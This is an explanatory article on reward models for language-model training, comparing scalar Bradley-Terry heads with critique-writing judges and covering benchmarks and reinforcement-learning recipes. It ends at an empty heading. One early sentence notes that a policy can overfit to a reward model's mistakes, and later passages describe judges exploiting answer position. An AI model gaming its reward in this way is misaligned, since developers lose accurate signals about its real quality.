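# Reward models that write a critique before scoring, compared with scalar reward models

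## Two ways to build a reward model

A reward model is a machine-learning model that grades another model's answers. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use the grades to train a model to give better answers or to pick the best of several answers it has written. The usual reward model reads a question and an answer and returns one number. A newer kind is a language model that writes a critique of the answer and then states its verdict as text.

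Developers need a reward model because people can often recognise a good answer without being able to define one. A program can check a sum or run code against tests, and the result can serve directly as the reward, but no such program measures whether a summary is clear. For these cases, developers collect human judgments and train a model to predict them, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

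The training data consists of preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two answers, the one an annotator preferred (called "chosen") and the other (called "rejected"). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper behind the InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues gathered many pairs at once by asking each labeler to rank four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The labels are noisy, since labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

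### Two uses of a reward

In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. The method does not change the language model. If the reward model made no mistakes, the method would succeed whenever at least one of the N answers was good. With an unreliable reward model, a larger N also means more chances for a bad answer to get the top score.

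In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from the starting model, because a policy can overfit to the reward model's mistakes.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples a group of answers to one prompt and computes an advantage for each. It subtracts the group's mean reward from the answer's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

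### The scalar head and the Bradley-Terry loss

A scalar reward model starts from an ordinary language model, which is a type of neural network called a transformer. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers for each one, called its hidden state. Normally, a final layer converts the last token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. To build a scalar reward model, developers replace that layer with a "scalar head", a linear layer that multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. The model takes in the prompt and answer together, and the scalar head converts the last token's hidden state into a single score, without the model writing any text. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs this way from a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters. They chose that size partly because training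 a reward model with 175 billion could be unstable.

Annotators supply choices and no scores, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The rule comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(chosen preferred) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

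Here r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The Bradley-Terry loss for one pair is the negative natural logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the difference of 1.5 gives a probability of about 0.82 and a loss of about 0.20. If the scores are swapped, the probability drops to 0.18 and the loss rises to about 1.70. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. Training lowers the average loss over thousands of pairs, and most of the adjustment comes from pairs that the model ranks wrongly or can barely separate.

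The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point themselves before reinforcement learning, by shifting the scores so that answers written by their labelers averaged zero. The amount added can also vary from prompt to prompt, since the two answers in a pair normally share a prompt. For that reason, according to *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning across prompts. This doesn't affect best-of-N or GRPO, because both compare answers to the same prompt. A shift doesn't change which answer scores highest, and it cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group mean. The shift would matter for a fixed cutoff, such as discarding every answer that scores below 0.8.

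Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order, so any increasing transformation of the true reward will do, even one that changes the differences between rewards. This is plainly right for best-of-N, but GRPO needs somewhat more because its advantages depend on the spacing between rewards. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 give the middle answer an advantage of zero, while rewards of 1, 2 and 10 keep the same order but give it a negative advantage.

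The same paper notes that the Bradley-Terry model is an odd choice for reward modeling. In a public chatbot ranking that uses Bradley-Terry, 130 models played more than 26,000 matches each on average, which is plenty to estimate one strength per model. In reward modeling, a given answer typically appears in only one comparison, so its score depends on how well the network generalises from the text of other answers. The loss function alone gives little indication of how well this works on unfamiliar material.

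### Scalar models that do not use Bradley-Terry

In mathematics, a solution can be labeled correct or incorrect without comparing it to another, and researchers often call a reward model for this task a verifier. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) describes the prevalent method, also its baseline, as fine-tuning a language model as a classifier with binary cross-entropy. The logistic function converts the model's raw score into a probability p that the solution is correct. The loss is −log p for a correct solution and −log(1 − p) for an incorrect one.

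Bradley-Terry and binary cross-entropy assign different losses to the same scores. If a correct solution scores 2.0 and an incorrect one scores 0.5, the Bradley-Terry loss for the pair is only 0.20, so training changes the scores little. Under binary cross-entropy, the correct solution has a predicted probability of being correct of 0.88 and a loss of only 0.13. The incorrect one has a probability of 0.62 and a loss of 0.97, so training keeps pushing its score down, past zero. A raw score of zero therefore means even odds of being correct on every problem, whereas it has no such fixed meaning under Bradley-Terry.

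The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists both objectives as standard for models with a scalar head. The name a paper gives its reward model is a poor guide to which objective it used. Lambert notes that some authors train on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution and call the result an outcome reward model, although the loss is still Bradley-Terry. When a paper reports that a critique-writing judge beat "the scalar baseline", the baseline's training objective is worth checking.

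### Judges that answer in text

A generative judge keeps the language model's normal output layer and gives its grade as text. The simplest version, the verdict-only judge, gives the grade without writing a critique first. Zhang and colleagues append the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" to a problem and its solution, and use the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" as the score. The score is still a number between 0 and 1, but it comes from the model's normal output layer instead of an added one.

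A critique-then-verdict judge writes out its reasons before giving a verdict, so the verdict can draw on those reasons. In one of the paper's examples, a man cancels a $60 cable package and buys three streaming services: one at $10, and a bundle of two that normally cost $10 each, at 20% off. The proposed solution overlooks the word "each", prices the bundle at $8 and arrives at a saving of $42. The bundle actually costs $16, and the saving is $34. The classifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The critique-writing judge worked through the steps, flagged the bundle price as wrong, and gave a score of 0.0015, averaged over its verdicts from several critiques. The authors picked the example to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often a critique catches an error that the classifier misses.

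A hybrid exists as well. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of the field, uses the name "semi-scalar" for models that write a critique and also produce a number from a separate head. That makes four designs:

| Design | Writes a critique first | Where the grade comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar head | No | One number from an added layer |
| Verdict-only judge | No | A verdict token, or its probability |
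| Critique followed by a scalar head | Yes | One number from an added layer |
| Critique-then-verdict judge | Yes | A verdict token, or its probability |

A critique-then-verdict judge differs from a plain scalar head in two ways, because it writes a critique and it outputs a word instead of a number. If the judge performs better, either difference could be the cause. To isolate the effect of the critique, one can compare a verdict-only judge with a critique-then-verdict judge, or a plain scalar head with a scalar head that follows a critique. To isolate the effect of the output format, one can compare the plain scalar head with the verdict-only judge, or the two critique-writing designs with each other.

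Even these comparisons isolate the effect of the format only if the models share a starting model, data and training method, and they often don't. The verdict-only judge in *Generative Verifiers* is trained to output "Yes" for correct solutions and "No" for incorrect ones, which is nearly the same as the binary cross-entropy objective of the classifier it is compared with. By default, however, Zhang and colleagues also trained their generative judges to write correct solutions, and the classifier's objective has no such term. A gap between the two could come from that extra training as well as from the format. The mismatch would be larger with a Bradley-Terry baseline, because the baseline would learn from pairs of solutions and the judge from single ones.

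### Grading one answer or comparing two

A pointwise judge grades one answer at a time, while a pairwise judge compares two and picks the better one. Scalar reward models are pointwise when used, even if they were trained on pairs of answers. The yes-or-no judges just described are also pointwise, but many other generative judges are pairwise. Lambert reprints a well-known pairwise prompt from the chat evaluation MT-Bench, which tells a language model to compare two assistants' answers, give a short explanation, and end with a code for the first assistant, the second, or a tie.

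A pairwise judge can compare two answers directly, but its output is hard to use for either of the two uses of a reward. GRPO needs a number for each answer, so training with a pairwise judge requires converting wins and losses into scores. Comparing every pair in a group of eight answers takes 28 judgments, while a pointwise model needs only eight.

Language model judges that read two answers in sequence are also known to favour an answer for its position. Under Bradley-Terry, swapping the answers only flips the prediction, because the formula subtracts one independent score from the other. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) deals with position bias by asking every question twice, once with the answers in each order.

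### The benchmarks and their chance levels

Much of the evidence on reward models comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of answers where the better answer in each case is already known. A model's accuracy is the share of cases in which it picks the better answer. Four benchmarks are relevant here, and their scores are not directly comparable.

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) built *RewardBench* to test reward models more reliably than held-out human preference data allows, since annotator disagreement limits accuracy on that data to between 60 and 70%. The benchmark has 2,985 prompts in chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning (which includes code). Each prompt has one chosen and one rejected answer, so random guessing would score 50%.

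*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unreleased questions from real users, in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, math, safety, focus and ties. In the first five, a model must pick the one right answer out of four, so chance is 25%. Questions in the ties domain have several right answers ("Name a color of the rainbow"), and the score depends partly on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Some later papers leave out the ties domain. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for instance, reports results on the remaining 1,763 prompts, so its averages are not comparable with the official ones.

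*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) covers chat, code, math and safety with about 1,300 prompts. Each prompt has a correct answer and a subtly wrong one, and each answer is written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing each version of the correct answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt, and random guessing would get 50% right. In three of the nine, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and a model that rewards length or formatting can score below 50% on those three.

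JudgeBench contains 350 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to difficult questions in general knowledge, reasoning, math and coding. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, which keeps their style similar. Tan and colleagues show a judge each pair in both orders and count it as wrong if its two verdicts contradict each other. A pairwise judge that guessed at random each time would be right in both orders only 25% of the time, and one that always chose the first answer would score zero. A scalar reward model scores each answer separately, so the order doesn't affect its ranking and random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

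## How a critique is written and turned into a score

In 2024, three research groups published reward models trained to write critiques, and later judges build on their designs. In all three, the model reads a prompt and an answer, then samples a critique one token at a time, as a chatbot writes a reply. The designs differ in how they turn the critique into a score. Preference data normally contains labels but no reasons, so the designs also need critiques to learn from, and they get them from different sources.

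### The probability of "Yes"

The verifier that Zhang and colleagues built grades solutions to problems with a checkable answer. Call the problem x, the proposed solution y, and the yes-or-no question that follows them q. In these terms, the verdict-only score described earlier is

score(x, y) = P("Yes" | x, y, q)

The vertical bar means "given". Best-of-N needs this number because a judge may answer "Yes" to all 16 solutions of a problem, and the answers alone would leave them tied. The probability of "Yes" usually differs between solutions, so it can still rank them.

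The critique-writing version first gets the instruction "Let's verify step by step" and writes a critique c. Only then does it get the question q:

score(x, y, c) = P("Yes" | x, y, c, q), where c is a sample from P(c | x, y)

The model bases its verdict on the problem and the solution as well as the critique, and the formula does not require the verdict to follow from the critique.

A second critique of the same solution may take a different route and end with a different probability. Zhang and colleagues therefore sample K critiques and average the scores:

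average score(x, y) = (1/K) × [score(x, y, c₁) + … + score(x, y, c_K)]

They use K = 32 unless they state otherwise. They call the procedure majority voting, but it averages probabilities instead of counting verdicts. For example, three critiques that end with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 give a score of 0.6, while a count would give two votes out of three.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the verifier to assign higher probability to each successive token of example texts. Each text contains a critique, the question q and the correct verdict, "Yes" or "No". The verdict has no separate loss and is a single token after a critique that may run to hundreds, so most of the training signal concerns how to write the critique.

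Zhang and colleagues add a second term to the loss:

loss = L(verification examples) + λ × L(correct solutions)

L is the fine-tuning loss on each set of texts. The second term is the loss for the training on correct solutions mentioned earlier, and its weight λ is 1/4 for grade-school math and 1/3 for two string-manipulation tasks. Adding this term improved verification on every task tested, with and without critiques, but too large a λ made it worse.

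### Making critiques to train on

For the string tasks, such as joining the last letters of a list of words, a short program can write a flawless critique by checking each letter in turn. A program like this can't critique solutions to math word problems, so Zhang and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro to write those critiques. They first had Gemini generate 50 solutions to each of about 7,200 training problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and kept at most 16 correct and 16 incorrect solutions per problem. They then trained the smaller Gemma verifiers on Gemini's critiques.

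The simplest method is to have a model critique each solution and keep the critiques whose verdicts match the answer key. Because there are only two possible verdicts, a random guess passes this filter half the time. If a model can work out the correct verdict for 60% of solutions and guesses on the rest, 80% of its critiques pass, and a quarter of those are lucky guesses. Zhang and colleagues found that critiques filtered this way were often poor.

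To fix this, they showed Gemini a reference solution while it wrote the critique. This could be any of the model's own solutions that reached the correct final answer. They labeled it "Expected Answer" in the prompt and instructed the model to use it to find mistaken steps. They still applied the verdict filter afterwards. Critiques written with a reference solution trained a clearly better verifier than those written without one, and several critiques per solution worked better than one. They suspect that the variety keeps the verifier from learning the errors of any single critique.

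The verifier never gets the reference solution, either in training or in use. Its critiques still contain lines that begin "Expected Answer", a format left over from the recipe, but the verifier now works out the calculation that follows. In the cable-subscription problem described earlier, such a line gives the correct bundle price of $16. The verifier in effect solves the problem while grading the solution, which may be part of why training it to write correct solutions helps.

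The correctness labels can also be wrong, because a program assigns them by comparing final answers. It can reject a correct answer in an unusual format or accept a correct answer that rests on faulty reasoning. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep critiques only for solutions where more than half of the sampled critiques agree with the program. This removes many bad labels, but it probably also removes some of the most instructive examples. If an error is so subtle that most critiques miss it, the rule discards the solution as if it were mislabeled.

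### A critique followed by a scalar head

Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, kept the scalar head and gave it more to read. Their model has two output layers on one shared network: the ordinary language layer, which writes the critique, and a scalar head, which produces the score r(x, y, c) from the prompt, the answer and the critique together. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with a critique added to each side:

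loss = −log σ(r(x, y₊, c₊) − r(x, y₋, c₋))

Here y₊ is the chosen answer and y₋ is the rejected one. Each critique discusses only one answer, so the judge is pointwise, and best-of-N or GRPO can use its score directly.

The training data came from models throughout. For each prompt in a mix of two public datasets, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two answers. A far larger model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, chose the better answer and wrote a critique of each, under instructions to be thorough, not to bother with politeness and not to give a numerical score. Training then has three stages:

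1. Fine-tune the base model to imitate the larger model's critiques.
2. Let the fine-tuned model write its own critique of every answer in the dataset, and put these in place of the larger model's.
3. Add the scalar head and train the whole model on the new dataset, with the Bradley-Terry loss plus λ times the loss for writing critiques. The second part keeps the model from forgetting how to write them.

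Stage 2 improves the reward model, even though it replaces good critiques with worse ones and doesn't filter out the bad ones. Ankner and colleagues tested it by training a version of stage 3 on the larger model's critiques instead. Average accuracy on RewardBench fell by 5.60 percentage points for the model with 8 billion parameters and by 3.03 points for the one with 70 billion. The full method's advantage over a plain scalar reward model was 4.65 points at the 8-billion size, so without stage 2 that model was less accurate than the scalar one. In best-of-16 selection, the share of answers that beat a fixed opponent fell by 3.31 points for the 8-billion model and 1.56 points for the 70-billion one.

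The paper attributes the drop to a mismatch between training and use. In use, the head receives critiques from its own model because the 405-billion-parameter model is no longer available. A head trained only on the larger model's critiques has probably learned to rely on them too heavily. Those critiques are unusually reliable in this experiment because the same model also produced the preference labels. A head trained on its own model's critiques has been exposed to their mistakes and can learn how much weight to give them.

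### Choosing between two answers

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) uses pairwise judges, which are given the user's question x and two answers, labelled A and B, and return one of the two letters as the verdict. The verdict-only judge is trained to minimise −log P(v | x, A, B), where v is the letter of the preferred answer. The critique-writing judge uses the MT-Bench prompt without the option of a tie.

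To turn such verdicts into a reward for reinforcement learning, Mahan and colleagues compare each new answer with a fixed reference answer to the same prompt. If p is the probability that the new answer wins, the Bradley-Terry formula from the previous section, solved for the difference in scores, gives

reward = log(p / (1 − p))

The value of p can come from the probability of the verdict token or from the share of critiques that favour the new answer. If 24 of 32 critiques favour it, p is 0.75 and the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. A unanimous vote makes the reward infinite, so rewards based on vote counts would need a cap. Mahan and colleagues derived the formula but tested their judges only on accuracy.

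The comparison covers three ways to train the critique-writing judge, all starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The "self-taught" recipe adapts an earlier method for teaching models to reason. The judge writes critiques for a third of the training pairs and is then fine-tuned on the critiques that reached the right verdict. The updated judge repeats this process on the next third, and then on the last. This requires no stronger model, but the judge learns only from cases it already gets right.

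Another recipe puts the failed critiques to use through Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model directly on pairs of better and worse texts. Each pair here consists of a critique that led to the right verdict and a critique of the same two answers that led to the wrong one. For a critique c with verdict v, let D(c, v) be the log-probability that the judge being trained writes them, minus the log-probability under a frozen copy of the starting judge. The loss is

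loss = −log σ(β × [D(right) − D(wrong)])

This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss, with D in place of the score and a constant β, which Mahan and colleagues set to 1. At the start, the judge and its copy are identical, so both values of D are zero and the loss is 0.69. Training lowers the loss by shifting probability towards the critique with the right verdict. Because D is computed over the critique and verdict together, training reinforces every sentence of that critique, including any that are false.

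In the remaining method, the prompt includes a label showing which answer won, and the model explains why that answer is better. The judge then trains on these explanations with the label removed from the prompt. This produces a critique for every pair, including pairs the judge would have got wrong.

The table gives accuracy after three rounds on held-out pairs from the two datasets Mahan and colleagues trained on: UltraFeedback, which covers general requests, and UltraInteract, which covers math, code and logic. With 32 critiques, the final verdict is decided by majority vote.

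| Recipe | UltraFeedback, 1 critique | UltraFeedback, 32 critiques | UltraInteract, 1 critique | UltraInteract, 32 critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-taught, right verdicts only | 66.1% | 67.4% | 78.1% | 80.1% |
| DPO, right against wrong verdicts | 72.1% | 73.6% | 85.6% | 90.2% |
| Written backward from the label | 71.2% | 73.2% | 90.4% | 90.8% |

Before any training, the same Llama model scored 67.8% on UltraFeedback and 68.8% on UltraInteract with 32 critiques. The self-taught recipe therefore did not improve accuracy on general requests, though it did on reasoning. DPO scored higher than the self-taught recipe on both, which suggests that the failed critiques contain much of the useful information.

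The backward recipe matches DPO on familiar data but scored below the untrained model on RewardBench. Mahan and colleagues suspect the mismatch that Ankner and colleagues found: the training explanations differ from what the judge would write by itself, and on new material the judge stops writing like them. A simpler problem may also be that a model told the winner in advance can argue for it without finding evidence that would have led a reader to the same choice. Zhang and colleagues give the model a different kind of hint, a reference solution, which it must compare with the response to find out whether the two disagree.

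Mahan and colleagues also found that the source of the critiques can greatly affect a judge's accuracy. They fine-tuned the Llama judge on correct-verdict critiques from GPT-4, a much stronger model, and its accuracy on UltraFeedback fell to 62.9%, below that of the untrained judge. Two more rounds of training on the judge's own critiques raised it to 71.7%, while a judge trained on GPT-4's critiques throughout stayed at 62.6%. But when the first-round critiques came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy fell over the next two rounds, from 70.5% to 69.6% on UltraFeedback and from 77.1% to 63.4% on RewardBench, even though the judge was again training on its own critiques.

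Training on another model's critiques does not always harm a reward model. Zhang and colleagues' Gemma verifiers learned from critiques written by Gemini and did well. These critiques follow a rigid pattern of step, expected result and check, which may be easier for a smaller model to reproduce than free-form commentary on a chat answer.

### Right verdicts from wrong critiques

Every recipe that filters on the verdict can keep critiques with faulty reasoning, because the filter checks only the verdict. A sample output in the paper by Zhang and colleagues is one example. The solution being checked equates √53 with √49 + √4, which is 9. The error is splitting the square root across a sum. The verifier's critique instead rejects 53 = 49 + 4, which is correct, and incorrectly calls √53 a prime number. It then marks the remaining steps wrong because of the first one and ends with "No". That verdict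 is right, so a filter would keep the critique as a training example.

The way the verifier dismissed the later steps is a known failing. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, noticed that a judge that has marked one step incorrect becomes more likely to mark the following steps incorrect. A judge generates its critique from left to right, and each part depends on the text before it, so an early mistake can affect everything after it, including the verdict.

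Even when a scalar head produces the score, the score can disagree with the critique. Ankner and colleagues show a randomly drawn example in which the problem is to find the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal. The answer is −2, and the rejected response gives −1. The critique from their 70-billion-parameter model marks −1 as correct, but the head still scores the right response higher, at 0.0193 against 0.0046. The head takes the responses as input along with the critiques, so it can rank the responses correctly despite a wrong critique, and Bradley-Terry training fully rewards it for doing so.

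In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges reach correct verdicts with flawed critiques. They used a dataset in which human annotators had explained their preferences, and counted a critique as flawed if it didn't sufficiently match the human one. Among correct verdicts, the share with a flawed critique was 44% for a 7-billion-parameter judge trained to reason, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures could be somewhat high, since a critique can make a valid point that the annotator didn't mention. On math problems, the same models almost never reached a correct answer through invalid reasoning. A math answer can be any number, so it is harder to guess than a pairwise verdict, which has only two options. Wrong verdicts nearly always came with flawed critiques, so filtering by verdict discards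 few sound critiques, but it keeps many flawed ones.

Khalifa and colleagues measured the effect of filtering critiques by the final verdict alone. Their judge labels every step of a math solution as correct or incorrect, and their data includes human labels for each step. They built one training set from only the critiques that agreed with all the step labels. For the other, they kept any critique whose label for the final step matched whether the solution's answer was correct, much like an ordinary verdict filter. The stricter filter left 65,000 critiques and the looser one 128,000. They then used the two resulting judges to guide a small model's search for solutions, and the judge trained on the smaller set was clearly better. A critique that must get six steps right is much less likely to pass by luck than one that must get a single verdict right. However, step labels are expensive, and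 a chat answer has no obvious steps to label.

A newer approach keeps the DPO recipe of Mahan and colleagues and changes the pairs. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, sample eight judgments of each pair of answers and grade the critiques on three points: whether their claims hold up, whether they cover the issues that matter, and whether they support the verdict. Other language models do the grading. The ranking formula is

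total = (O + λQ) / (1 + λ), with λ between 0 and 1

where O is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and Q is the quality of the critique on a scale from 0 to 1. Since λ is below 1, even the best critique with a wrong verdict ranks below the worst with a right one. When all eight verdicts are right, the older recipe has nothing to contrast. Sun and colleagues can still pair the best critique with the worst, provided the gap in quality is large enough, and about 3,000 of their 8,000 training pairs are of this kind.

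Accuracy on RM-Bench was higher than with training on verdicts alone from the same source data, rising from 73.5% to 76.2% for a judge built on Qwen3-8B and from 63.3% to 67.0% for one built on Llama-3.1-8B. This is decent evidence that the content of the critique matters even when the verdict is right. Part of the gain could also come from information about the answers that the grading models add through their choice of pairs.

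### The noise in a single critique

Sampling adds randomness to the score, even if the judge is well trained. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, a solution makes an arithmetic mistake with minutes and hours and arrives at 12% instead of 20%. The verifier's score for it averaged 0.25 over 32 critiques. Khalifa and colleagues note that the probability of a "yes" token tends to be very close to 0 or 1. If that holds here, about 8 of the 32 critiques accepted the wrong solution.

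A judge that wrote only one critique would then score the solution near 1 a quarter of the time and near 0 otherwise, which gives a standard deviation of 0.43. Averaging 32 independent critiques reduces this to about 0.08. The reduction is especially important for best-of-N, which picks the solution with the highest score. If 16 wrong solutions of this kind each get a single critique, the chance that at least one scores near 1 is 99%.

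A developer can avoid the randomness by always taking the most probable token. Each solution then gets the same critique and score every time, but the score still depends on one line of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that averaging as few as two sampled critiques did better. In the results of Mahan and colleagues, going from one critique to 32 improved the DPO judge by 1.5 points on UltraFeedback and 4.6 on UltraInteract. The backward-trained judge gained only 0.4 on UltraInteract, so its verdicts there probably varied little from one critique to the next. This would be expected if it had learned to justify a verdict it had already reached, although it gained as much as the others on UltraFeedback.

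Averaging helped much less with a scalar head. Ankner and colleagues averaged the rewards from up to 16 critiques, which improved accuracy only in RewardBench's reasoning category, by at most 0.70 points for the smaller model and 0.49 for the larger. Within that category, the smaller model kept improving with more critiques only on problems with answers of one or two sentences. On problems with longer answers, its accuracy declined after eight critiques. Averaging made no difference to best-of-N results on open-ended requests.

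Averaging can remove only the error that varies from sample to sample. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) explains that the variance of the mean of K evaluations shrinks in proportion to 1/K, while the bias stays the same. In its experiments, accuracy rose from 74.7% with one evaluation to 77.5% with 16, but the gains tapered off because the evaluations tended to be wrong together on the harder cases. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports the same limit for repeated votes by one judge. If a judge overlooks the word "each" in the cable problem every time it reads it, averaging 32 critiques will produce the same wrong score as using one.

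## Training judges to reason with reinforcement learning

Training methods in 2024 used critiques collected in advance. In 2025, several research groups moved to online reinforcement learning, in which the judge writes new critiques at every training step and learns from the resulting rewards. The method comes from reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which learned to solve math problems from a reward for the correct final answer. Similarly, a program can check a judge's verdict against the preference label. The reward depends only on the verdict, so nobody has to write or grade critiques.

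### One training step on one pair

The judge is now the policy that GRPO trains. This example uses the formulas and group size given for the judge in *Think-RM* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025). In this example, the annotator preferred answer A to answer B.

1. The judge reads the prompt and both answers and samples eight outputs, each a critique with a verdict. Suppose six choose A and two choose B.
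2. A program gives each output a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
3. GRPO subtracts the mean reward (0.75) and divides by the standard deviation (0.46). The six right outputs get an advantage of +0.54 each and the two wrong ones −1.62 each.
4. The optimiser makes every token of the six right outputs more likely and every token of the two wrong ones less likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any probability by more than a set proportion in one step, and a penalty keeps the judge close to its starting point.

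The updated judge then writes the critiques for the next step. If all eight verdicts are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair. Some recipes use rewards of +1 and −1, which give the same advantages because GRPO rescales the rewards.

Most recipes share this step. They differ mainly in what the judge has to write and in how they prepare it beforehand.

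### Criteria and worked solutions

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built DeepSeek-GRM on Google's Gemma-2-27B. The judge reads all the answers to a prompt together and writes "principles", the criteria for judging answers to that prompt. It then critiques the answers and scores each from 1 to 10. During training, the judge receives a reward of +1 if it scores the best answer above all the others and −1 otherwise.

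A preliminary test suggested that good principles are valuable but hard to write. On the harder chat questions of RewardBench, the untrained Gemma model scored 59.1% without principles and 64.0% with its own. It scored 68.0% with principles from GPT-4o, filtered to keep only those that had led GPT-4o to the right verdict. That filter uses the test answers, so 68.0% is closer to an upper limit than to a fair score. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own unfiltered principles.

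Before reinforcement learning, the judge trains on sampled critiques that reached the right scores, leaving out questions that the sampling model always got right. Liu, Wang and colleagues measured how much each part of the recipe contributed to average accuracy on RewardBench and two other preference benchmarks, RMB and PPE. The full recipe scored 69.9%. Accuracy was 68.8% without reinforcement learning, 68.7% without the filtered critiques and 66.1% with neither. Reinforcement learning therefore added 2.6 points when the judge had not trained on the filtered critiques, but only 1.1 when it had. Removing the principles lowered accuracy by 2.4 points.

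The pairwise judge in *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) first labels the prompt as "chat" or "reasoning". For chat, it writes a rubric with weighted criteria, justifies the weights and compares the answers on each criterion. For reasoning tasks, such as math and code, it solves the problem itself and then checks both answers against its solution. The verifier of Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues had already done something similar with its "Expected Answer" lines.

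In one example, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The judge gives accuracy 40% of the weight, then marks one answer down for listing symptoms it considers untypical of the disease, including vision loss. Its verdict matches the label. But vision loss is a recognised complication of sickle-cell disease, so rewarding the verdict would reinforce a partly mistaken critique.

Chen and colleagues added the parts of their recipe one at a time to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning alone raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 85.8% to 89.5%. Adding rubrics raised it to 90.1%, and sorting tasks raised it to 90.8%. Fine-tuning the model on about 8,700 critiques from stronger models before reinforcement learning brought accuracy to 91.4%. Reinforcement learning alone supplied 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained, though Chen and colleagues conclude that it is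 insufficient. Fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on reasoning questions from 96.3% to 95.2%. Its clearer benefit may be stability. In runs with a 14-billion-parameter model, the reward rose smoothly with fine-tuning but dropped sharply near the end of training without it.

### Filtering the votes

DeepSeek-GRM also gains from voting over critiques. Each sampled critique can start from different principles, and an answer's final score is the sum of its scores across samples. Average accuracy was 67.9% with one random sample, 70.6% with eight and 71.0% with 32. (The 69.9% above comes from always taking the most probable token.) With eight samples, the fully trained judge gained 2.7 points and the judge that had only the fine-tuning gained 1.5, so reinforcement learning made voting more useful.

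Some of those samples are still poor. Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the "meta reward model", to predict from the principles and critique whether a sample's scores are right. The vote includes only the samples it rates highest. Keeping the best 16 of 32 raised accuracy from 71.0% to 72.8%, and keeping only the best one gave 71.5%.

The meta reward model is a scalar reward model trained with binary cross-entropy. The best DeepSeek-GRM result therefore comes from combining written critiques with a scalar model that grades them.

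### Right in both orders

A pairwise judge can earn rewards by favouring whichever answer comes first, since that answer is the better one half the time. To prevent this, *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts both orders of each pair in the same training batch and gives the judge a reward of 1 only if it picks the right answer both times. JudgeBench applies the same standard.

The training data is synthetic. For each of 17,000 real user requests, a language model altered the request and answered the altered version, which gave a plausible but worse answer to the original. Another 5,000 pairs each contain a correct and an incorrect solution to a math problem.

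EvalPlanner, an earlier judge, learned from the same data as J1 but through two rounds of DPO. On JudgeBench, the 8-billion-parameter J1 scored 42.0% and EvalPlanner 30.2%, slightly below the untrained model's 32.3%. At 70 billion parameters, J1 scored 60.0% and EvalPlanner 56.6%. On RewardBench, which shows each pair in only one order, J1 led by 2.7 points at the smaller size and trailed by 0.5 at the larger. J1's advantage is greater on JudgeBench, where consistency counts, so some of it probably comes from the consistency reward rather than the switch to online training.

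Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise version that reads one answer at a time and scores it from 0 to 10, so the position of the answers cannot affect it. Training needs no scores from annotators, because the program compares the judge's separate scores for the two answers in a pair and gives a reward of 1 if the preferred answer has the higher score.

### Longer reasoning

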